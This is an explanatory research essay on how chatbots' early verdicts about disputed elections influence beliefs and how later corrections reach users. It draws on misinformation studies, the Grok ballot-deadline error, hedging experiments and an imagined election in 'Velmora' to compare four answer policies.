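Sen and Lee (2026, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*) had a chatbot make a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came from the same chatbot, a second chatbot posing as an expert, or a web page. Belief in the claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale in all three cases, though the study, with 120 participants, may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The source of the correction did affect how much people trusted the first chatbot afterwards.

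Whether people want to believe a claim may matter more than whether it came from an AI. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which Americans read that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An automated fact-checker then told them that gun ownership had not changed. People whose views on gun control fitted the claim continued to believe it more than others did. This bias was weaker when the researchers described the fact-checker as 97% accurate than when they described it as 67% accurate. A chatbot that corrects its own verdict on an election gives users a reason to doubt its accuracy, and those who liked the first verdict are probably the most likely to do so.

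The source of a correction may also affect whether people share it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Sun and Pan with 754 people, who were more willing to share a fact-check than a simple rebuttal, whether the fact-checker was human or AI. They were also more willing to share a correction when its source differed from that of the original error. A court ruling that corrects a chatbot's early verdict meets that condition, and a chatbot that reports the ruling can quote the judges.

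### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to follow people from a chatbot's verdict on a disputed election to a court ruling that contradicts it weeks or months later. Such a study would randomly choose which people get a verdict, then later tell only some members of each group about the ruling. The people who got the verdict but didn't hear about the ruling would show how much the verdict's influence fades by itself. Those who heard only about the ruling would show what full correction looks like, which is the comparison missing from the conspiracy experiments. A survey some months afterwards would show whether the correction lasted.

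Ethics is one obstacle. Costello and colleagues rightly corrected every participant they had deliberately misled before letting them leave, so their study had no delay between the deception and the correction. Researchers could use an invented election instead, but then participants would have no stake in the result.

Researchers might also be able to study this in a real dispute, without misleading anyone. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so on the night of a contested election some voters will get a firmer verdict than others largely by chance. If enough of them later agreed to share their chat histories, researchers could compare what the two groups believe after the court has ruled.

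## Will the correction reach the people who heard the first answer?

Chatbot corrections worked well against conspiracy theories in a study whose participants had to go through them to finish. But someone who asks a chatbot about an election on the night of the vote can close the app and never raise the subject again. A correction's *reach* is the share of the early verdict's audience that also receives the correction. If reach is low, even a very persuasive correction leaves most of the verdict's influence in place.

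### What an update changes

A chatbot's answer can change after a court ruling because the system finds the news on the web, the company rewrites the standing instructions that the model gets with each question, or a new model replaces the old one months later. None of these changes the answer a user got on election night, which she may still remember and which stays in her chat history unless she deletes it.

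She could still find out by asking again, and the new answer would probably be right. NPR reporters and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). A ruling on a national election would get more coverage than most of those falsehoods, so chatbots should do better on it.

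People rarely double-check what they have just read. For *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler recorded the web browsing of 2,525 Americans late in the campaign. Supporters of the two main candidates went to Google within 30 seconds of visiting an untrustworthy site only 2% of the time, though some may have looked the story up later.

If a user reopens the old conversation, she will see the old verdict, with nothing to mark it as out of date unless the company has added a notice. If she types a new question there, the system normally gives the model the earlier exchange as well, so the reply can explicitly withdraw the verdict, which a reply in a new conversation can't do. But the reply can also build on the old verdict, especially if the system doesn't search again.

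Some chatbots keep notes about a user between conversations. A note that she had asked about the election could prompt the chatbot to bring up the ruling. But these notes mainly record facts about the user, such as her job or interests, and may not include what the chatbot told her. A note that she is "upset about the stolen election" would carry the early verdict into later conversations as though it were settled.

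The correction will most likely reach people through the news. When a court annuls a presidential election, most people in the country will hear about it, though someone abroad who asked a chatbot out of curiosity may not. But news reports won't include what the chatbot told each person earlier, so readers have to connect the news to that answer themselves.

### Grok and the ballot deadlines

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people on several social media platforms were sharing a false answer from Grok, the chatbot on X, that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. All nine states still allowed changes, so the Democrats could still put a new candidate on the ballot there.

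On 5 August the chief election officials of five states complained to X's owner, Elon Musk, in a letter from the office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, and it carried a disclaimer that they should verify its answers. But the officials wrote that people had captured the answer and posted it repeatedly, "reaching millions of people", and that Grok kept repeating the error until 31 July. They didn't explain the figure, which may count views rather than individuals.

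X later also changed Grok to direct people to Vote.gov, an official website, before answering questions about the election, according to Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*. The officials had suggested a different site but welcomed the change. X did not respond to Fernando's request for comment.

Both changes helped only people who asked Grok afterwards. The officials didn't ask X to contact anyone who had already received the false answer, and Fernando doesn't report that X did so. If the officials' estimate is even roughly right, most people who saw the error had never asked Grok anything but had seen a copy of its answer, which updating the chatbot couldn't change. X could have attached a correction to copies on its own platform, but not to those elsewhere.

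This error took ten days to fix. It should have been easy, because the deadlines were public record and the officials responsible for them were the ones complaining.

### The fabricated video of October 2026

Google and Microsoft acted faster over the fabricated accusation that their AI tools repeated to NewsGuard before the 2026 midterms. The accusation was against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. On 20 October, two weeks before election day, an X account posted a video of a man who claimed to be a former student of Talarico's and accused him of sexual assault. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the real former student said in a telephone interview the next day that he wasn't the man in the video and that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him. A detection tool rated the footage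 as more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

Google told AFP that its systems had "quickly updated" to show the latest reporting. Microsoft said Copilot had identified the claim as fabricated when more information became available. Both statements concern what the tools told people later, and in the remarks AFP quotes, neither company mentioned contacting anyone who had received the first answer.

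It isn't publicly known how many voters got the false answer. The false answers on record went to NewsGuard's testers, who already knew the accusation was false. But a Texan who got the same answer and then voted early could not have changed her vote, even if a correction had reached her the following week.

### How far corrections usually travel

Most of what researchers know about whether corrections reach people comes from fact-checks of websites and social media posts. Guess and colleagues found 111 people in their sample who had read an article that a fact-checker had rebutted. Only three of them, or 2.7%, also read the rebuttal. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. A quarter of Americans visited a national fact-checking site during the study, but people rarely read the fact-checks of the false articles they had seen.

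Fact-checks often arrive late or not at all. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumors on Twitter around the 2022 US midterms. Fact-checkers covered 63 of them. The first fact-check typically appeared four days after the rumor, by which time people had written 79% of the posts about it. Only 1.2% of posts about those 63 rumors linked to a fact-check. These figures count posts rather than readers, so they don't measure how many people saw a correction, but they make it unlikely that most did.

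Fact-checkers covered all nine rumors about suspicious-looking results, but only six of the 32 about people being unable to vote. Wack and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers prefer claims that are easy to disprove. A chatbot's mistaken verdict about a count might therefore attract a rebuttal sooner than one about intimidation at polling stations, where the evidence is mostly people's own accounts.

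A correction's reach can be far higher than 2.7%. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* reports a survey from early in the Covid pandemic in which, on average, fewer than half of the people who had seen a rumor had also seen a fact-check of it. But the survey relied on what people remembered seeing, and much of the world was following a single story then. A disputed presidential election might get similar attention within one country.

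Corrections also tend to reach people who already follow the news closely. *Trust the crowd* cites an analysis of more than seven million Twitter users in the United States and India in which the heaviest users accounted for most contact with fact-checks.

### Who missed the reporting on 2020

The best evidence on an actual election dispute comes from *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues. They recorded the web browsing of 1,596 Americans from September 2020 to January 2021, while courts were rejecting Donald Trump's lawsuits. An AI model then sorted the articles the participants opened by whether each one mentioned election fraud and how thoroughly it challenged claims that fraud was widespread. The last row of the table comes from an earlier version of the study, *Inattention and Differential Exposure*.

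| Around the 2020 election | Biden supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| News pages viewed, on average | 650 | 668 |
| Opened any article mentioning election fraud | 55% | 48% |
| Opened one that challenged fraud claims with evidence | 45% | 36% |
| Number of such articles opened, on average | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Opened a formal fact-check about fraud | 9% | 4% |

A few heavy readers pull these averages up. The median Trump supporter opened no article about election fraud in those months, and the median Biden supporter opened two.

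Trump supporters read as much news as Biden supporters, but from different outlets and on different subjects. Lavigne and colleagues estimated that the gap in how many evidence-based articles the two groups read would have shrunk by 45% if both had read about fraud in the same outlets, and by 33% if they had been equally interested in the subject. Choosing different articles within the same outlet explained only 3% of the gap. People therefore missed the unwelcome stories mostly because they never came across them, rather than because they saw them and skipped them.

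Reaching someone once may also not be enough. According to the earlier version, when Trump supporters read an article that questioned fraud claims, 34% of the time they read one that didn't question them within the next week. For Biden supporters, the figure was 17%.

These figures leave out television, social media posts and news apps, so many people who opened no article had probably heard that Trump was losing in court. But they lacked the explanation, which usually persuades people more than a denial alone. Similarly, after an annulment, the headline could reach nearly everyone while the judges' reasons reach only a minority.

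Lavigne and colleagues argue that fraud beliefs persist more because corrections don't reach people than because people resist evidence. In January 2021 they had about half of 3,847 Americans read an Associated Press fact-check. Belief in false claims about fraud fell among Trump's supporters as well as his opponents, but by only 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Low reach is a large part of the problem, but even if every Trump supporter had read that fact-check, most of those who believed the election was stolen would probably have gone on believing it.

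### Notifying the people who asked

The obvious remedy is to send the correction to everyone who received the error. *Correcting the Record* (2020), by the campaign group Avaaz, proposed this for social media. At the time, Facebook added warning labels to posts that fact-checkers had found false, but only people who saw or shared a post once it was labelled got the warning. Avaaz reported that a fact-check could take from two days to two weeks, and that a popular post had reached most of its audience by then.

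The proposal would require a platform to act once independent fact-checkers had found a post false or misleading and a significant number of people, such as 10,000, had seen it. The platform would alert each of them in the most visible way it had, then show them a correction at least as prominent as the post. It wouldn't have to delete anything.

To test the idea, Avaaz built an imitation of Facebook and commissioned two political scientists, Ethan Porter and Tom Wood, to run an experiment on it with 2,000 Americans. Participants scrolled through a feed containing up to five real false posts, such as one claiming that the climate activist Greta Thunberg was the highest-paid activist in the world. They then scrolled through a second feed with corrections to some of those posts, chosen at random. Averaged over the five posts, people who saw a false post and its correction were 49.4% less likely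 to believe the post than people who saw it without the correction. The drop was about the same for Republicans (50%) and Democrats (47%).

Avaaz was campaigning for the rule that this result supports, which is a reason for some caution, although outside academics ran the study. The corrections also came soon after the false posts, so the test can't show what a notice would do months later. In earlier trials of the design, over half of the testers said they didn't believe the corrections because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any.

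The 49.4% may understate how well the corrections worked, because some people would have believed the claim without seeing the post. As a made-up example, suppose 40% of people believe a claim after seeing the post, 20% believe it after the correction, and 10% would have believed it anyway. The post raised belief by 30 points and the correction removed 20 of them, so the correction halved belief but removed two-thirds of the post's influence.

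### Would it work for a chatbot?

A chatbot company is in some ways better placed to deliver corrections than Facebook was. It usually has a record of which account received which answer, and it can show a notice in the app. But it would have to decide which answers were wrong, and a chatbot's answers vary, whereas Avaaz's rule applies to one post that thousands of people have seen in the same form. A user who read that fraud was "unlikely" needs a different correction from one who read that the election was fair.

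No company could have staff read a million conversations, so it would need software to sort them. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of a million answers, 50,000 people would get a correction of something the chatbot had never told them. This could do harm, because some of them would first hear of the claim from the correction.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A company would have to search private conversations for political content to find the people who received the verdict, and the search would produce a list of everyone who asked whether the president stole the election. A government that has just survived such a dispute might want that list. The notice itself could be dangerous if it appeared on a shared phone. It would also miss people who used the chatbot without an account or deleted their conversations, and these are likely to include the users who have the most to fear.

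Governments might also want to use the system. Once a company can message everyone who asked about an election, a president who controls the courts can demand that it announce the courts' ruling. For social media, Avaaz proposed leaving the decision to independent fact-checkers rather than governments or platforms. For an election, those fact-checkers would have to say publicly whether people should believe the country's highest court, which could put them in danger too.

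Less intrusive designs avoid some of these problems. The company could place a dated notice inside the old conversation, visible only to someone who reopens it. This still involves sorting conversations, but nothing appears on a locked phone. The company could instead show every user in the country the same short message, saying that a court has ruled and that answers from before a certain date may be outdated. This needs no list and no sorting, and it reaches people who deleted their chats. But users won't learn from it whether their own answers were wrong, and many will dismiss it as they dismiss most banners.

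### How much difference reach makes

Suppose, for illustration, that a correction removes 80% of the first verdict's influence on each user it reaches. If it reaches 20% of the users who received that verdict, it removes 80% × 20% = 16% of the total influence, and 84% remains. If it reaches 80% of them, it removes 64%, and 36% remains.

Because the two percentages multiply, a company gains most by improving whichever is lower. At 20% reach, replacing this correction with a perfect one would reduce the first answer's remaining influence only from 84% to 80%. Doubling the reach to 40% would reduce it to 68%. Reach includes only people who read the correction, so if the company notifies 80% of users and a quarter of them open the notice, the reach is 20%.

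The calculation assumes that the people who receive the correction are typical of those who received the verdict. The browsing data from 2020 suggest that they are not, since the people most inclined to believe in fraud saw the least evidence against it. Suppose that half of the users wanted to believe the verdict, and that it moved them three times as much as it moved the rest. If only a fifth of the people the correction reaches come from that half, about 89% of the total influence remains, rather than 84%.

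The 84% figure also ignores fading. If only two-fifths of an early verdict's influence survives until a ruling a month later, as the persuasion experiments suggest, then 84% of that is about a third of the original influence. That looks less alarming, but the verdict had the most influence in the first days, when people were deciding whether to protest.

Retelling could matter more than either. Suppose each user repeats the verdict to one friend, and it influences the friend half as much as it influenced the user.

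| Share of total influence that remains | Correction reaches 20% of users | Correction reaches 80% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody repeats the verdict | 84% | 36% |
| Each user tells one friend, who never hears the correction | 89% | 57% |
| The same, but half of the corrected users also tell their friend about the correction | 87% | 47% |

When users repeat the first answer to friends, the company can't send those friends the correction because it has no record of them. Retelling therefore weakens a correction most when the correction reaches nearly all the users. The last row assumes that a correction works as well on a friend as on a user, and that half of the corrected users pass it on. Half is probably too high, since passing on the correction means admitting to having been wrong.

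The Grok case is more extreme than anything in the table. If 10,000 subscribers had received the false deadlines and a million other people had seen copies, a notice to every subscriber would have reached about 1% of the people who saw the error. The rest would have seen the correction only if people had chosen to post it, as they had the error.

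## How should an AI word its answer before the ruling?

The usual advice is to hedge, which means marking a claim as uncertain with words such as "may" or "still under investigation". Experiments support this advice only in part, and hedging has drawbacks. The reasoning is that a chatbot that answers "officials may have altered the count" claims less than one that answers "officials altered the count", so it should have less to undo if a court disagrees.

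### Does a hedge make a claim less persuasive?

In some experiments, hedging an explanation didn't make people believe it less. Brand, Scholl and Meyerhoff (2022, *In Case of Doubt for the Speculation?*) had people read news headlines about various events. Some read an explanation stated as fact, and others read one that investigators were still checking. Both raised belief by the same amount compared with no explanation. Readers noticed the hedge, but they may have accepted the tentative explanation because they had no other, much as people hold on to a corrected claim when nothing replaces it.

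Hedges mattered in a study of AI answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100. Participants then read an AI's answer and could move the slider again. The answers were hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or confident ("undoubtedly").

| Tone of the AI's answer | Average move toward the AI's position | Share of cases in which people moved away from it |
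|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 23% |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 18% |
| Confident | 13.2 points | 17% |

(The last column follows from the paper's counts. Its text gives a much higher figure for confident answers, which doesn't fit them.)

Hedged answers had about a third less effect than answers that were neutral in tone. But neutral answers were the most persuasive, so a chatbot that merely avoids sounding certain won't weaken the influence of an early verdict and may strengthen it. Participants also misread which side the AI had taken about one time in ten, whatever its tone.

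The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of hedge. The AI in the study by Wu and colleagues expressed doubt about its own answer, while the headlines in the other study said an investigation hadn't finished. "The court hasn't ruled yet" is closer to the headlines, so by itself it may do little to weaken any explanation the AI gives with it. Neither study tested what happens after a correction.

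Hedging weakens the influence of right answers as well as wrong ones. In the factual half of the AI study, the answers were always right, so hedging left people further from the truth. Suppose a chatbot judges four disputes out of five correctly, and hedging cuts the shift in users' beliefs from 15 points to 10. Users then move 5 points less toward the truth in four disputes and 5 points less away from it in the fifth. By that count, hedging is worthwhile only if a wrong belief does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. That is possible, since a wrong belief might send someone into a street full of soldiers. But it is better to match the strength of the answer to the evidence, so that people end up about 80% sure of a claim that is 80% likely to be true.

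### Taking back a claim that nobody quite made

A chatbot can also imply a claim without stating it. Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, found that implied claims are especially hard to correct. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes their first experiment, in which 357 students read 13 short bulletins about a jewelry theft at a couple's home. In one version, the couple's son "may have taken" the jewelry box. Another version instead mentioned his recent gambling debts, and a third mentioned only that the couple had a son. About half of each group also read that he had been away on business and couldn't have done it. Twenty minutes later, everyone answered questions such as how the thief had got into a locked drawer.

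The correction reduced people's reliance on both the stated and the implied accusation, but much less for the implied one. The same happened in a second experiment, where the correction also pointed to someone else. Students who had read the implied version were no more inclined to disbelieve the correction than those who had read the stated one.

One explanation is that readers who infer the son's guilt for themselves build a richer story around it. Another, from Pacific Standard's *How Speculating Newscasters Keep Us Less Informed*, is that a denial easily replaces a stated claim but has nothing to replace when the claim was only implied. If a chatbot says that 600 results forms are "still missing", a reader may conclude that somebody hid them. A ruling that nobody altered the count wouldn't contradict anything the chatbot had told her.

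The finding has not held up well in other stories. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Some misinformation is more easily countered*, tested 115 people, in groups as small as 11, with the warehouse fire and a new story about a van crash. In the fire story, the correction clearly worked against the stated claim but not clearly against the implied one. However, before any correction, people had mentioned the paint and gas more often when the story stated the cause, so the correction had more to remove. In the crash story, the correction worked well against both the stated and the implied claim.

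Connor Desai's doctoral thesis, *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2018), includes the same experiment and adds one about a head injury. She concludes that none of the three stories supports the claim that implied misinformation is harder to correct. The same fire data are therefore treated as a successful replication in one work and as no evidence in the other, which suggests that nobody should rely on them heavily.

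A 2025 preprint, *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it*, seems to suggest the opposite. Participants heard news reports, some of which included a correction by the news source. They remembered explicit claims better than implied or hedged ones, whether or not the source had corrected them. When the source corrected itself, participants relied less on the claim, but their trust in the source didn't change.

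| Study | Claims it compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and colleagues, 2022 | Stated as fact, or still under investigation | Belief and memory, with no correction | Equal effect on belief |
| Rich and Zaragoza | "May have taken" the box, or has gambling debts | Use of the claim in reasoning | The implied claim resisted correction more |
| Connor Desai and Reimers | Investigators "suspect" paint and gas, or paint and gas were present | Use of the claim in reasoning | Same pattern for the fire, not for the crash |
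| *Continued memory for misinformation* | Explicit, or implied and hedged | Memory for the claim, and trust | People remembered the explicit claim better |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The "explicit" accusation against the son was itself hedged, since it was only that he "may have" taken the box. The theft experiment therefore found that a hedged accusation was easier to correct than an innuendo, but it didn't compare a hedged accusation with a flat one. The preprint also measured memory rather than belief, and a listener can remember a claim well while knowing that it is false.

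Hedging a claim does not seem to make it harder to correct, and people may remember less of it. Insinuating the claim has no clear advantage and might be worse. None of the experiments behind these findings involved a wait of several weeks.

### Will people remember the hedge?

Over weeks, a reader might forget the "may" in an AI's answer and remember the rest. In a related pattern that psychologists call the *sleeper effect*, a message that people first doubted because something about it seemed untrustworthy gains influence as they stop connecting the doubt with the message.

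*Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues. In the first, 503 people rated health headlines, some of which began with a word like "Shocking!" People believed those headlines less than the plain versions. When they rated them again 54 days later, without the opening word, their belief had risen. Later experiments found the same rise after two weeks. Reminding people that the headline had originally said "Shocking!" didn't prevent the rise, so forgetting the word can't fully explain it.

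This is only indirect evidence about hedges, because "Shocking!" makes readers suspicious of the headline's writer, while "may" can make a writer look careful. The headlines were also true, so readers became more accurate as their belief in them rose.

More direct evidence suggests that people can remember hedged wording better than certain wording. When Brand and colleagues tested people's memory of headlines, people misremembered facts as speculation more often than speculation as fact, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A follow-up study, *When Linguistic Uncertainty Spreads Across Pieces of Information* (Brand, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2023), found that speculative headlines made people remember unrelated factual ones as less certain. The effect appeared even when only six of 24 headlines were speculative, and it grew steadily with their number. Showing all the factual headlines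 first didn't prevent it.

A chatbot has reason to hedge sparingly. If every sentence about an election contains "reportedly" or "may", users could start to doubt things that nobody disputes, such as how many results forms the commission has published.

### What hedging costs

Hedging can reduce trust. In *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023) gave 415 Americans a news article about Covid vaccine research in April 2021. Half read a version with words like "may" and "could", in which the scientists also admitted what they didn't know. Those readers trusted the scientists and the reporting less. The effects were small, and appeared only among people who were less interested in hearing about scientific uncertainty, 40% to 56% of the sample depending on the measure. In earlier studies on subjects such as cancer, hedging had often increased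 trust. A disputed election is probably more like the pandemic, because people are anxious and want an answer.

The doubt also spread to a question the article had treated as settled. The hedges were about whether side effects show that a vaccine is working, and every version assured readers that people without side effects had no reason to worry. Readers of the hedged version were still less willing to get vaccinated. In an election, doubts about the count could similarly make people distrust the voting.

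In some versions, Ratcliff and colleagues also described the research as a "preprint" that outside experts hadn't yet evaluated. This changed nothing, and only a quarter of participants could give a recognizable definition of the word. Someone who doesn't know what the court can do may understand just as little from "a petition is pending."

People also share uncertain messages less. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues found this in more than two million tweets about scientific findings and in an experiment with AI-written posts (*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, 2024). Less sharing may be a benefit for an early verdict, because a company can't send a correction to people who heard the verdict secondhand. But more confident claims, including false ones, may then spread further than the careful answer. Some people who share the careful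 answer will also drop the hedge, as journalists did with the observers' caveats in Kenya.

### Warning people in advance

A chatbot could warn users that early claims can keep influencing them after a correction, instead of weakening the claim itself. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) tested such warnings in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, with 125 students in five groups of 25. The students read a story about a minibus crash whose passengers were supposedly elderly. Four of the groups later learned that this was wrong. Some of these students had read a general warning beforehand that news reports aren't always double-checked. Others had read a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect and gave two examples. The researchers then counted how often the students' answers relied on the passengers being old.

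| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction with the passengers' true identity | 2.22 |

The specific warning cut references to the retracted claim by almost half compared with the retraction alone, about as much as telling people who had really been on the bus. The general warning seemed to help students who remembered the retraction, but its apparent overall benefit could have been due to chance. This fits the finding that ChatGPT's standard disclaimer has no detectable effect.

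In a second experiment, students got the specific warning and then learned that the passengers were young hockey players. They still averaged 1.04 references, and 17 of 42 made at least one. A comparison group that read about hockey players from the start made none, so the corrected claim was still influencing the warned students.

An election chatbot could copy the specific warning almost word for word. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang placed it before the story because later warnings had often worked less well against other kinds of memory error. That suggests putting it before the verdict rather than in small print underneath. The students answered questions 15 minutes after reading the story, so it is unknown whether the warning would still help two months later. A voter may have forgotten it by the time a court rules.

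### Four policies

On the day of the 2024 US election and the day after, ChatGPT responded to about two million questions about the results by directing people to news organizations such as the Associated Press and Reuters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability*. The main advantage of OpenAI's policy is that a user who gets no verdict has nothing to unlearn. It also suited that election, because the news agencies soon had an answer. In a disputed election, they may have only the claims of both sides, so the referral doesn't help the user, and she can easily ask a less careful chatbot. If the dispute is about the electoral commission, the commission's website is a source controlled by one of the parties.

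A chatbot can instead report who says what. "The commission says it counted correctly" remains true whatever the judges decide, so the company never has to withdraw it. But a list of claims can make a baseless denial look as credible as a well-documented accusation, or a baseless accusation look as credible as a well-documented denial. Users may still adopt one side's explanation, as readers of the speculative headlines did. Adding sources doesn't necessarily solve this, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

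The third policy is a provisional judgment with a stated level of confidence: "Probably not, with about a 15% chance that I'm wrong." The chatbot gives the user its best reading of the evidence and tells her from the start that the answer could change. A number may also be better than a vague phrase. Earlier studies that Stavrova and colleagues review found that verbal hedges reduced trust slightly, while numerical ranges mostly didn't.

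The number has to be right, though. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they sounded certain. Even an accurate number may not help people much. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people more readily accepted advice that came with a high confidence score, but made no better decisions, partly because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another study it describes, hedging made people accept fewer of the AI's answers but didn't improve their own accuracy. Someone who wasn't at the count is in a similar position, because she can't independently tell whether the chatbot is right this time.

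How an AI expresses uncertainty also affects whether people check its answer. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify an answer themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), however, people agreed with the AI more when it marked individual words as uncertain. When it marked particular relationships within the answer as uncertain, they clicked fewer links and searched the web less, seemingly because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A short statement about the whole answer looks safer than marking parts of it, though in that experiment such a statement lowered people's confidence in their own conclusions.

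A plain verdict is short and hard to misread, so it is the most useful answer when it is right. But it is also the hardest to defend when a court later sees evidence that the chatbot couldn't have seen. If a company's chatbot gives the same flat "no" to a million people and is wrong, it has misinformed all of them.

For a disputed count, the provisional judgment seems the best of the four. Declining to answer and reporting claims both avoid error mainly by leaving the user to judge, often with less information than the chatbot has. But the company should first test its model's stated probabilities on past disputes. If they are unreliable, a careful report of the evidence on each side would be better than a falsely precise number.

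### When caution helps the people seizing power

If soldiers surround parliament and arrest the president on live television, a chatbot that says "some call this a coup, while others describe it as restoring order" gives the soldiers' account the same weight as what viewers saw. Adding that no court has ruled implies that people should wait for a ruling, but the soldiers may control the court by the time it issues one.

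No experiment seems to have tested whether cautious answers help a coup succeed, but this objection is reasonable. People who want to stop a seizure of power usually have to act together within hours, while those carrying it out mainly need everyone else to hesitate, so doubt about what is happening favors those seizing power.

A chatbot should hedge only what is uncertain. It can state without qualification that soldiers have arrested the president, then add that the arrest appears to fit the usual definition of a coup. It can also mention any serious legal question, such as whether parliament had already dismissed him.

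It is hard for an AI to recognize when the facts are clear. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture because it hadn't searched for the news. A company that tells its chatbot to speak plainly in an emergency will also get more errors stated with confidence unless it makes the chatbot search first. Early reports of a coup can be wrong too, and a false one could cause a panic that brings soldiers onto the streets.

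### What OpenAI's published rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. This promise gives some protection against a government that asks for a friendlier verdict, but it doesn't cover every product built on the same model, because outside developers can explicitly set a different point of view.

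In at least an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule about expressing uncertainty was easier to override than the rule about objectivity. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules that only an explicit instruction can override, and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which context can also override. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who lifts a guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a pirate. A user who demands a one-word answer about an election might lift the guideline on uncertainty in the same way.

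These rules narrow the choice of policy but leave several options open. A truthful and objective chatbot could report what each side says, offer a provisional judgment, or give a plain verdict if the evidence were strong enough. OpenAI adds that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the answer a voter reads may not match the written rule.

### Four answers about one election

Imagine a country called Velmora. On 12 May, the electoral commission declares President Ilse Maran re-elected by 210,000 votes. Her opponent, Joren Tal, says that officials altered the totals, and petitions the Constitutional Court, which must rule by 30 June. On 20 May, someone asks a chatbot whether Maran stole the election. A chatbot that declines might answer:

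> I can't judge that while the case is before the court. The Constitutional Court must rule by 30 June, and international news agencies are reporting on the hearings.

The user learns when to look again, and almost nothing else. A report of who says what gives her more:

> The electoral commission says President Maran won by 210,000 votes. Joren Tal says officials altered the totals. He has published photographs of 85 results forms that differ from the commission's figures. The commission says the differences are copying errors. The Constitutional Court must rule on his petition by 30 June.

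Every sentence will still be true in July. But the answer leaves out how many votes the 85 forms affect, which is the first thing a person needs to know in order to weigh them. A provisional judgment could include it:

> This is an early answer, based on what was public on 20 May. People often keep believing early answers about an election after a court rejects them, even when they remember the ruling, so it's worth checking again after 30 June. Cheating probably didn't change the winner, though I think there's roughly a 15% chance that it did. The commission says that Maran won by 210,000 votes. Tal has published 85 results forms that differ from the commission's figures by about 9,000 votes in all. The commission hasn't published the forms from 600 of the 12,000 polling stations, so outsiders can't check those totals. The Constitutional Court can order a recount. If a recount moved more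 than 105,000 votes from Maran to Tal, Tal would be the winner and my answer would change. The court could also annul the election because of the missing forms, without finding that anyone cheated.

The plain verdict is much shorter:

> No. Maran won by 210,000 votes, and the forms that Tal disputes affect only about 9,000.

Both numbers in the answer are correct, which makes it convincing. But it leaves out the 600 polling stations that nobody outside the commission can check. If the judges later find that officials changed the totals there, their ruling will contradict a belief that readers seemed to have good reason to hold.

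Some features of the provisional answer rest on experiments, while others only seem sensible:

| Feature of the provisional answer | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The warning that people go on believing early answers | Evidence: a specific warning almost halved references to a retracted claim, though only in a short laboratory session |
| Few hedges, all attached to the judgment | Evidence: speculation made people remember unrelated facts as uncertain, and more speculation made this worse |
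| "Roughly 15%" instead of "it's possible" | Some evidence that numbers cost less trust than verbal hedges, but none that a chatbot's estimate for a disputed election would be accurate |
| Facts in a separate paragraph from the judgment | Reasoning: it shows users what they can check, but separating facts from speculation didn't protect people's memory of the facts |
| The court's deadline and powers | Reasoning: the date tells users when to look again, and the powers tell them why it matters |
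| What would change the answer | Reasoning: it may make a later reversal easier to accept, but nobody seems to have tested this |
| No insinuation | Weak evidence: implied claims resisted correction more in a story about a theft, but not reliably in others |

The answer is also long, and some users will read only the first two paragraphs. They would still get the warning, the date and the judgment, but not the reasons.

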